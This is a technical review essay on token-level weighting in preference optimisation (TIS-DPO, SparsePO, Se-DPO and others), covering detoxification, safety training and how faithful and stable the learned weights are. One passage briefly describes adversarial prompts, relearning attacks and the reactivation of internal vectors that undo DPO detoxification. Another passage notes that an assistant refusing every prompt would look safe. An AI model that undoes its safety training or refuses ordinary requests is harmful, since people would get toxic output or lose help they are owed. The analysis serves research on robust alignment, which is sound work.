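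Neither result shows that the improvement came from reducing the probability of a few toxic words. The dangerous content that safety classifiers detect often extends over a whole response, and TIS-DPO's weights suit such content better than a lone insult. Suppose half of a rejected 200-word response is dangerous instructions, and each of those words gets 1.65, the highest weight TIS-DPO allows in a rejected response. If the other 100 words have a weight of 1, the instructions' share of the total weight rises from 50% to 62%. The share of a one-word insult with the same weight would rise from 0.5% to 0.8%. The change in emphasis is modest in both cases, but it affects many more tokens when the harmful material is long.

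Testing helpfulness as well as harmlessness is important because an assistant could get an excellent safety score by refusing every prompt, which would make it useless. Such an assistant would also rarely produce toxic text, so a lower toxicity score is convincing only if the model still answers ordinary questions well.

A safety classifier may accept a harmless recipe that ends in an insult, so an experiment on harmlessness also needs a toxicity classifier. The experiment should report the two scores separately so that progress on one doesn't hide a failure on the other.

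### Rewarding each sentence for its toxicity

An older experiment combined finer-grained training with a direct toxicity score. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used reinforcement learning to make GPT-2-large less toxic. Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, gives a reward after each sentence. If $P$ is Perspective API's toxicity score for the text so far, the reward for sentence $j$ is

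$$r_j = P(y_{1:j-1}) - P(y_{1:j})$$

where $y_{1:j}$ is the response up to the end of that sentence. A sentence that raises the toxicity score gets a negative reward, and one that lowers it gets a positive reward. The comparison method gives a single reward of $1-P(y)$ at the end of the response.

In this example with invented scores, the score of an empty response counts as zero.

| Sentence | Toxicity of the text so far | Reward |
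|---|---|---|
| Happy to help. | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| You must be an idiot. | 0.75 | −0.70 |
| Let the dough rise for an hour. | 0.55 | +0.20 |

The sentence rewards add up to −0.55. The single reward for the whole response would be 1 − 0.55, or 0.45. The totals differ by exactly 1 for any response, because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. The sentence rewards therefore rank complete responses in the same order as the single reward. Like Attention Based Credit, which divides a response's score among its words, they change only the timing of the reward.

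The timing of the sentence rewards helps because it separates the advice about the dough from the insult before it. With a single reward at the end, all three sentences share the same low reward, and training must compare many responses to find which sentence caused it. The sentence rewards show immediately that it was the second. But the third sentence gets a positive reward for diluting the insult, so a policy could recover some of the lost reward by adding polite padding. The single reward has the same weakness, since padding also lowers the final toxicity score.

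Wu and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts. Rewarding each sentence led to less toxic continuations than giving one reward for the whole text, and the continuations remained about as fluent as the original model's. Toxicity also fell faster during training. This supports the idea that more precise feedback can help reduce a model's toxicity.

This experiment is weaker support for learned token masks. The feedback scores whole sentences, so "You", "must" and "be" get the same reward as "idiot". More importantly, the feedback comes from a classifier that scores toxicity explicitly, whereas SparsePO has to infer what matters from preference labels. Perspective API also supplied both the rewards and the final scores, which raises the same problem as using one sentiment classifier to create the labels and evaluate the results. GPT-2-large was already old in 2023 and was trained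 to continue text, not to converse, so its results may not carry over to assistants.

### Lower toxicity that is easy to reverse

Yang and colleagues measured toxicity directly in four models and found that ordinary DPO, which gives every token equal weight, cut toxicity scores by at least half. Equal weights already work well on pairs that differ clearly in toxicity, so token weighting would be an improvement only if it lowered toxicity further or achieved the same reduction with less damage to the model's other abilities.

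*REPO* (2026), which introduces the detoxification method Representation Erasure-based Preference Optimization, argues that methods such as DPO and NPO (Negative Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO that trains only on unwanted responses) make harmful text less likely but leave the model vulnerable. Even if such a model has a low toxicity score on ordinary prompts, people can still get toxic text from it with *adversarial prompts*, written to get round the training, or *relearning attacks*, which use a little further training to bring the old behaviour back. Similarly, Lee and colleagues made a DPO-trained model toxic again by reactivating a few of its internal vectors.

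The paper also cites evidence that *linear probes*, simple classifiers applied to a model's hidden states, can still find harmful directions after DPO-style training. By itself this isn't necessarily a fault, because a model has to recognise an insult to moderate a discussion or explain why a comment is offensive. The attacks are stronger evidence of a problem because they can make the model produce toxic text again.

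REPO treats detoxification as a token-level preference problem. It compares the model's internal representations of toxic and benign continuations and trains the toxic ones to become more like the benign ones. According to the paper, REPO, unlike the baselines, makes deep, localised changes to neurons that encode toxicity. Yang and colleagues found that DPO's effect, by contrast, came from small shifts across most of the network.

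REPO is relevant to token weighting because it trains at the token level and directly targets toxicity, and its abstract attributes part of its effect to working at the token level. But REPO also changes the training objective. DPO and SparsePO adjust token probabilities, while REPO also changes how the model represents text. An advantage over DPO could therefore come from erasing the representations, with the token-level approach contributing little. Making the model represent toxic and benign text similarly may also reduce its ability to tell them apart, which would be a serious problem for an assistant used to moderate comments.

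Benchmarks and win rates cannot show whether a model trained with SparsePO would withstand these attacks. If the mask concentrates training on a small set of insults, the model may learn to avoid those words but still express the same contempt with different ones. It may also start using the insults again after a short round of further training. An average toxicity score on ordinary prompts would not reveal either problem.

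## Do the weights pick out the words that matter?

A better safety score or win rate doesn't show that a method gave the most weight to the right words. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that people often confuse when they judge explanations of a model's decisions. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people, and *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached the decision.

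This distinction applies slightly differently to token weights, because they shape training rather than explain a single decision. Weights are plausible if they are high on the words people would mark. Every weight enters the loss, so faithfulness depends on whether it matters which tokens get the high weights. If it does, training with different weights should produce a worse model. A third property is *stability*, which means that a method picks the same tokens throughout training and across repeated runs.

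A mask can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. If a mask highlights "idiot" in every rejected answer, but training with random weights produces an equally polite model, the mask is plausible but not faithful. A mask that emphasises line breaks is implausible, but it is faithful if replacing it with any other weights produces a less polite model.

### Two film reviews

The evidence that SparsePO's weights are plausible is a set of heatmaps for a single preference pair. Both reviews begin "Though I saw this movie", but the writer of the chosen one had to watch the film again and found the acting pretty good, while the rejected one calls the storyline weak. The heatmaps colour the tokens of each review for TDPO v2 and for SparsePO's two kinds of mask. Christopoulou and colleagues report that TDPO gives some weight to every token in the chosen review, while the independent mask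 favours only phrases that express sentiment, such as "watch it again". The common mask covers more tokens and is slightly noisier.

"Watch it again" is a reasonable choice, though most readers would probably mark "pretty good" first. But the colours show each token's reward multiplied by the mask, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than the mask itself. A dark token may therefore have an ordinary mask value and a large reward, which DPO can produce without any mask.

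The heatmaps of KL divergence are even harder to interpret. Christopoulou and colleagues take a low value to mean that the policy has stayed close to the reference model at that token. But each value is the KL divergence multiplied by the mask, so it is 0 whenever the mask is 0, however far the policy has moved.

They also conclude that the words important to the preference get high rewards and low divergence, and so need to stay near the reference model. Arithmetic alone could produce this pattern, because any unlikely word that training makes somewhat more likely will have a high reward and a low divergence. In the "quiet delight" example, training raised the probability of "delight" from 0.02 to 0.08, a token reward of 1.39. If the other words lost probability in proportion, the KL divergence at that position is only 0.05, because it averages over the whole vocabulary.

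One pair is also weak evidence of how often the masks highlight the right words. Suppose a mask highlights 20% of tokens at random, and a review contains three words that express its sentiment. The mask has a 49% chance of highlighting at least one of them and a 0.8% chance of highlighting all three. Someone looking through 100 such reviews has a 55% chance of finding at least one with all three highlighted. Christopoulou and colleagues don't explain how they chose their pair. Choosing a clear example, even in good faith, would favour reviews in which the mask happened to look sensible.

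### Four dangerous requests and a check by GPT-4

TIS-DPO's visualisations cover four prompts, each with a refusal as the chosen response and a set of instructions as the rejected one. The prompts ask how to use hacked customer data for marketing, start a pyramid scheme, hide money in offshore accounts and get into a neighbour's bank account. Liu and colleagues report higher weights on safety-related words in the refusals and on words that promote dangerous content in the instructions, though they acknowledge some noise. These images are more direct evidence than SparsePO's because they show the weights themselves, but four prompts is a very small sample.

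Liu and colleagues also tried to measure plausibility. They asked GPT-4 to list the words that made a response harmless, then checked how highly TIS-DPO ranked those words among all the tokens in the response. Random weights would give an average percentile of about 50.

| Source of TIS-DPO's weights | Average percentile of GPT-4's words | Safe responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| Two models trained with DPO | 88.3 | 96.7% |
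| Two models trained on chosen or rejected responses | 77.8 | 89.6% |
| One model with two instructions | 69.1 | 75.9% |

The three methods rank in the same order by agreement with GPT-4 and by safety, as we would expect if finding the right words helps. With only three methods, though, the match could easily have another cause. For example, the DPO-trained models may give better weights on every kind of token.

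A percentile of 50 is also too easy a standard. If half the tokens in a response are function words and punctuation, and GPT-4 lists only content words, a rule that ranks content words above all other tokens, but in random order, would reach 75. The weights from two instructions fall below that, and those from models trained on the separate responses barely exceed it. Only the DPO-based weights do clearly better. Even with those, about 23 tokens in a 200-token response would rank above a typical word on GPT-4's list.

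The instructions to GPT-4 may also have influenced the result. They use the refusal to help with the hacked customer data as a worked example and list "unethical", "use", "any", "better" and "addressed" as its harmless words. Few readers would say that "any" made the refusal harmless. If Liu and colleagues chose these words because TIS-DPO weighted them highly, the example would have encouraged GPT-4 to agree with the method.

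Se-DPO, which updates its token weights during training, gives high weights to instruction tokens and variable names in code and to characters' names in stories. It also sometimes gives high weights to line breaks in poetry, which Zhao and colleagues consider sensible because line breaks carry a poem's structure. But a reader asked why one story was better than another would be unlikely to mark the characters' names. None of these three papers compares its weights with words that people marked, although collections such as HateXplain and ToxicSpans contain thousands of texts suitable for this comparison.

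### Replacing SparsePO's mask with random numbers

Christopoulou and colleagues tested faithfulness once, on Pythia-410M, using the same preference pairs as in their tests of the mask's design. In one run they replaced the learned mask with random numbers between 0 and 1. In another they used a binary mask, which sets every positive value to 1 and everything else to 0. They scored the models on the six general benchmarks from the dialogue experiment.

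| Mask | Mean of the other five benchmarks | IFEval, instructions | IFEval, prompts | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 4.28 | 23.02 | 12.57 | 8.14 |
| Random | 4.54 | 20.26 | 9.61 | 7.51 |
| Binary | 4.37 | 18.71 | 8.50 | 7.01 |

The learned mask's lead over random weights comes entirely from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. On the other five benchmarks, random weights did slightly better on average. On IFEval, the model with the learned mask followed every instruction in 68 of the 541 prompts, against 52 for the model with random weights. The standard error of this difference is about 10, so a gap of 16 is not strong evidence that the learned mask is better.

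The learned mask also had more chances to score well, because its 8.14 is the best result from the five weight decay strengths that Christopoulou and colleagues tried. The average of the five is only 0.24 above the random mask's score, and the lowest is below it. The paper reports no repeated runs for either mask, so we can't tell how much the random mask's score would change with a different random seed.

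Even a reliable lead would show little about toxic words, because the test measured neither toxicity nor preference. At most, it would show that the learned mask left the model better at following checkable instructions. The comparison also leaves out the starting model and a model trained with DPO. As in the dialogue experiment, the learned mask may have scored higher because it changed the model less.

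Random weights also differ from learned ones in more than which tokens they emphasize. They average 0.5 and are almost never exactly zero, while a learned mask can have a different average and many zeros. If the random weights are redrawn each time the model sees a pair, they amount to equal weights of 0.5 with added noise. The test then mostly compares a learned mask with equal weights at half the usual $\beta$.

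The binary mask keeps a selection of tokens but drops the differences in weight among them. If the benefit came mainly from selecting the right tokens, this version should have kept much of it, yet it scored below random weights. One possible reason is that the mask never changed from its initial values during training. A function that outputs only 0 or 1 is flat almost everywhere, so no gradient passes back through it to the mask network. Training such a mask requires a workaround, and Christopoulou and colleagues don't mention one.

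### Replacement tests for other methods

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with three kinds of weights on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. Their measurements were much closer to the purpose of the training. A safety classifier judged the models' responses, and two other models scored them for harm (lower is better) and helpfulness.

| Weights | Safe responses | Harm | Helpfulness |
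|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated by TIS-DPO | 96.7% | 0.1 | 8.0 |
| Equal | 74.9% | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Random | 21% | 9.2 | 6.5 |

The test in which random weights did so badly was probably unfair. Liu and colleagues describe these weights as random numbers between −0.5 and 1.5. If that description is literally accurate, a quarter of them would be negative, whereas TIS-DPO's own weights are always positive. The policy would then have learned to make about a quarter of the tokens in each dangerous response more likely, as happens with MaPO's negative weights. A fairer test would have shuffled TIS-DPO's weights among the tokens of each response, keeping their values and changing only which tokens received them.

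The comparison with equal weights is more convincing because it shows a gap of 22 points on a relevant measure. Extra computation doesn't explain the gap, since DPO reached only 79.8% with about as much computation as TIS-DPO. Liu and colleagues report no repeated training runs here either, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Dutulescu and colleagues used a better control for GAW-PO. They compared its weights with random and uniform weights that had the same average, and GAW-PO beat both. This is good evidence that it mattered which tokens got more weight. But the benchmarks were mostly mathematics, reasoning and code, where a wrong step may be easier to isolate than the words that make a text insulting.

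*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (SePO) provides a different kind of test by training on only the 30% of tokens that an oracle selects. SePO beat competing methods, which suggests that the other 70% weren't essential. But this result doesn't show that the oracle chose the right 30%, since a random 30% under the same loss might also have done well.

Huang and colleagues tried several other sources of weights for AttentionPO, and two of the results raise doubts about what its attention weights measure. The first result came from using attention from different layers of the 32-layer Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last layer worked best, but the first layer did better than the middle ones. In the first layer, the model hasn't yet combined information from different words, so attention depends only on which tokens are present and where, and can't reflect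 a judgement about which response is better.

They also restored the high attention that the model gives to the first token of a response, which AttentionPO normally resets because the token is seldom important. This put about 8% of the total weight on an uninformative token, roughly thirty times the average. The win rate on Arena-Hard fell only from 52.1% to 51.6%, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 60.8% to 61.1%. The MT-Bench score, out of 10, fell from 7.19 to 6.93. A method that depended heavily on finding the right words should have done worse after this change, although the other tokens kept the same weights relative to one another.

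Neither SparsePO nor TIS-DPO has been tested with the ranking reversed, so that the least important tokens get the most weight. This would be the strictest version of the test, because if training still improved, the original ranking could hardly have been the reason.

### Do the important tokens stay the same?

Zhao and colleagues tracked the token rewards of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through one epoch of DPO on 2,000 preference pairs. At 15 points during training, they ranked the tokens in 200 test examples by the size of their rewards, ignoring the sign. The tokens with the largest rewards early in training overlapped by 56% with those at the end.

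The 56% overlap is well above chance, though it has been described as limited. In a 200-token response, the top 20% is 40 tokens. About 22 of those would be in the top group both times, whereas two random selections would share about 8. DPO therefore identifies many of its eventual top tokens early, but it later replaces nearly half of the early group.

Their own method, Se-DPO, was less stable. In a separate run, the top 20% of tokens by weight early in training shared only 33.6% with the top 20% at the end, or about 13 tokens out of 40. The rank correlation with the final weights rose steadily from 0.49 early in training to 1.0 at the end, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the weights settle. But the final weights must correlate perfectly with themselves, and weights that changed at random would also get closer to their final values over time. A learning rate that shrinks towards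 zero, as it does in their main experiments, would slow the changes whether or not the weights had become more accurate.

Their remedy is to recompute the weights on every batch. For roughly the first 4% of training, every token has a weight of 1. After that, a small network $f$ sets each weight:

$$c_t=\frac{f(|\hat r_t|,H_t)}{\text{mean of } f \text{ over the response}},\qquad H_t=-\sum_v \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)$$

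Here $\hat r_t$ is $\beta$ times the token reward, and $H_t$ is the *entropy* of the reference model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The aim is to give large rewards more weight and noisy ones less. In the underlying theory, the best weight is proportional to the size of the true reward divided by the variance of its noise. A token with a reward of 2 and a variance of 1 should get eight times the weight of a token with a reward of 1 and a variance of 4.

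The network has only 65 parameters, and its only inputs are a token's reward and entropy. It therefore gives an insult and a comma the same weight if they have the same reward and entropy. Any information about which words matter has to come from the token rewards, which DPO is learning at the same time.

To test whether updating the weights matters, Zhao and colleagues also trained models with weights frozen at the end of the 4% warmup. Two automatic scorers, PairRM and ArmoRM, supplied the preference labels. Each cell gives the results for DPO, frozen weights and Se-DPO, in that order.

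| Model and scorer | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 41.7 / 42.3 / 47.2 | 30.4 / 31.2 / 42.6 | 8.0 / 8.0 / 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 41.2 / 50.6 | 36.2 / 38.3 / 43.3 | 8.2 / 8.1 / 6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 / 30.1 / 34.2 | 23.2 / 23.8 / 28.8 | 7.9 / 7.8 / 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 41.2 / 44.4 | 26.4 / 27.3 / 29.6 | 8.0 / 7.9 / 7.9 |

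Se-DPO beat both alternatives on the first two benchmarks in every setting. Its responses were longer, but with ArmoRM's labels it still led DPO on Llama-3-8B by 47.4% to 38.2% after correcting for length. But on MT-Bench, it scored 0.6 and 1.3 points lower than DPO with the larger model. With PairRM's labels, that model scored above 9 for writing and 3.9 for mathematics.

On Llama-3.2-3B, Se-DPO's Arena-Hard win rate varied erratically with the length of the warmup: 22.1% with no warmup, 28.8% with 4%, 22.8% with 20% and 25.2% with 50%. If the early rewards are mostly noise, a longer warmup should do little harm, yet two of the four settings fell below DPO's 23.2%. These swings suggest either that the method is fragile or that single runs vary by several points.

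### Outdated weights and fixed weights

Zhao and colleagues' experiment shows that early rewards make poor permanent weights, which is a narrower claim than their argument that any fixed set of weights becomes outdated as training continues. They froze the weights after 4% of training, when by their own account the rewards are least reliable. SePO and the DPO-based version of TIS-DPO use models that have already finished training, so they avoid this problem. A proper test of fixed weights would compare Se-DPO with weights frozen from the end of an earlier run.

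SparsePO's mask changes throughout training, although Zhao and colleagues list it among the methods that treat importance as roughly fixed. In some of the film review runs, the mask kept 20% of the tokens at first and 80% at the end, so at least three quarters of the tokens it kept at the end were ones it had initially excluded.

Whether a change in weights is a fault depends on what the weights are supposed to measure. If somebody rejected a response because of an insult, that reason stays the same throughout training, so a weight meant to mark it shouldn't change. A weight meant to track what the policy still has to learn should change, because once the policy has stopped writing "idiot", training further against that word achieves little, and some other difference between the responses may deserve attention. Se-DPO's results support using this second kind of weight, but it is a poor guide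 to why people rejected a response.

The papers on SparsePO, TIS-DPO and Se-DPO don't report whether their weights are stable across repeated runs. This check matters most for SparsePO, because its mask starts from random values and tends to reinforce the policy's early changes. Two runs on the same pairs could settle on different tokens and still reach similar scores. AttentionPO computes its weights from the frozen reference model before training, so the same model and data will always produce the same weights. But weights can be stable without picking out the words that matter, as when a rule assigns them by token position alone.

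### How a mask can help without finding the right words

A mask could improve training by weakening the KL term, regardless of which tokens it picks. SparsePO's divergence mask can shrink that term until the loss is close to DPO's with a reward mask, which would help wherever the extra KL term does harm. This probably doesn't explain the dialogue results, because DPO, which lacks the term, and TDPO v1, which has it in full, had nearly equal averages there. That comparison is less useful if SparsePO's KL term had the opposite sign to TDPO v1's.

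A mask can also change how long each pair influences training. As in the recipe example, lower weights make the margin grow more slowly, so the pair keeps its influence for longer. Halving every weight also halves the gradient, but AdamW, the optimiser in the SparsePO experiments, rescales each parameter's updates by the recent size of its gradients, which largely cancels the reduction. The policy then moves further than it would have with equal weights of 1. In the dialogue experiment, DPO and SparsePO both used a $\beta$ of 0.1, so a mask with an average weight other than 1 could have changed the result in this way.

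Changing only the balance between long and short responses can affect results substantially, even when every token keeps its share of the weight within its response. In AttentionPO, Huang and colleagues made such a change by removing the factor for response length from their loss and raising $\beta$ from 0.005 to 2. This leaves the overall strength almost the same for a response of average length, about 360 tokens. The win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 52.1% to 44.6%, a larger difference than many of the gaps between competing methods.

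Random weights might even help by adding noise. A mask that ignores different tokens on each pass makes it harder for the policy to memorise whole responses. *Dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reduces overfitting in a similar way. This could be one reason random weights did nearly as well as SparsePO's learned mask.

These explanations fit some methods better than others. Se-DPO keeps the average weight in every response at 1, so it can't gain from a change of scale. Liu and colleagues halved and doubled all of TIS-DPO's weights, and the share of safe responses stayed between 95.2% and 96.7%, so scale doesn't explain TIS-DPO's 22-point lead over equal weights. The KL term doesn't explain it either, since removing that term lowered the result by only 1.4 points.

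Part of TIS-DPO's lead may still come from the balance between the two responses. Its weights can range from 0.61 to 4.48 in a chosen response but only from 0.22 to 1.65 in a rejected one, so the chosen response may count for more overall. Halving or doubling every weight preserves any such imbalance, but setting every weight to 1 removes it. The comparison with equal weights therefore changes both the emphasis on particular words and the emphasis on the chosen response.

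Liu and colleagues report that the rewards of chosen summaries rose during training with TIS-DPO and fell with DPO. But they include the weights in TIS-DPO's rewards, so a response's reward can be positive even though the response has become less likely. For example, if one token has a reward of +1 and a weight of 3, and another has a reward of −2 and a weight of 1, the weighted sum is +1 but the unweighted sum is −1.
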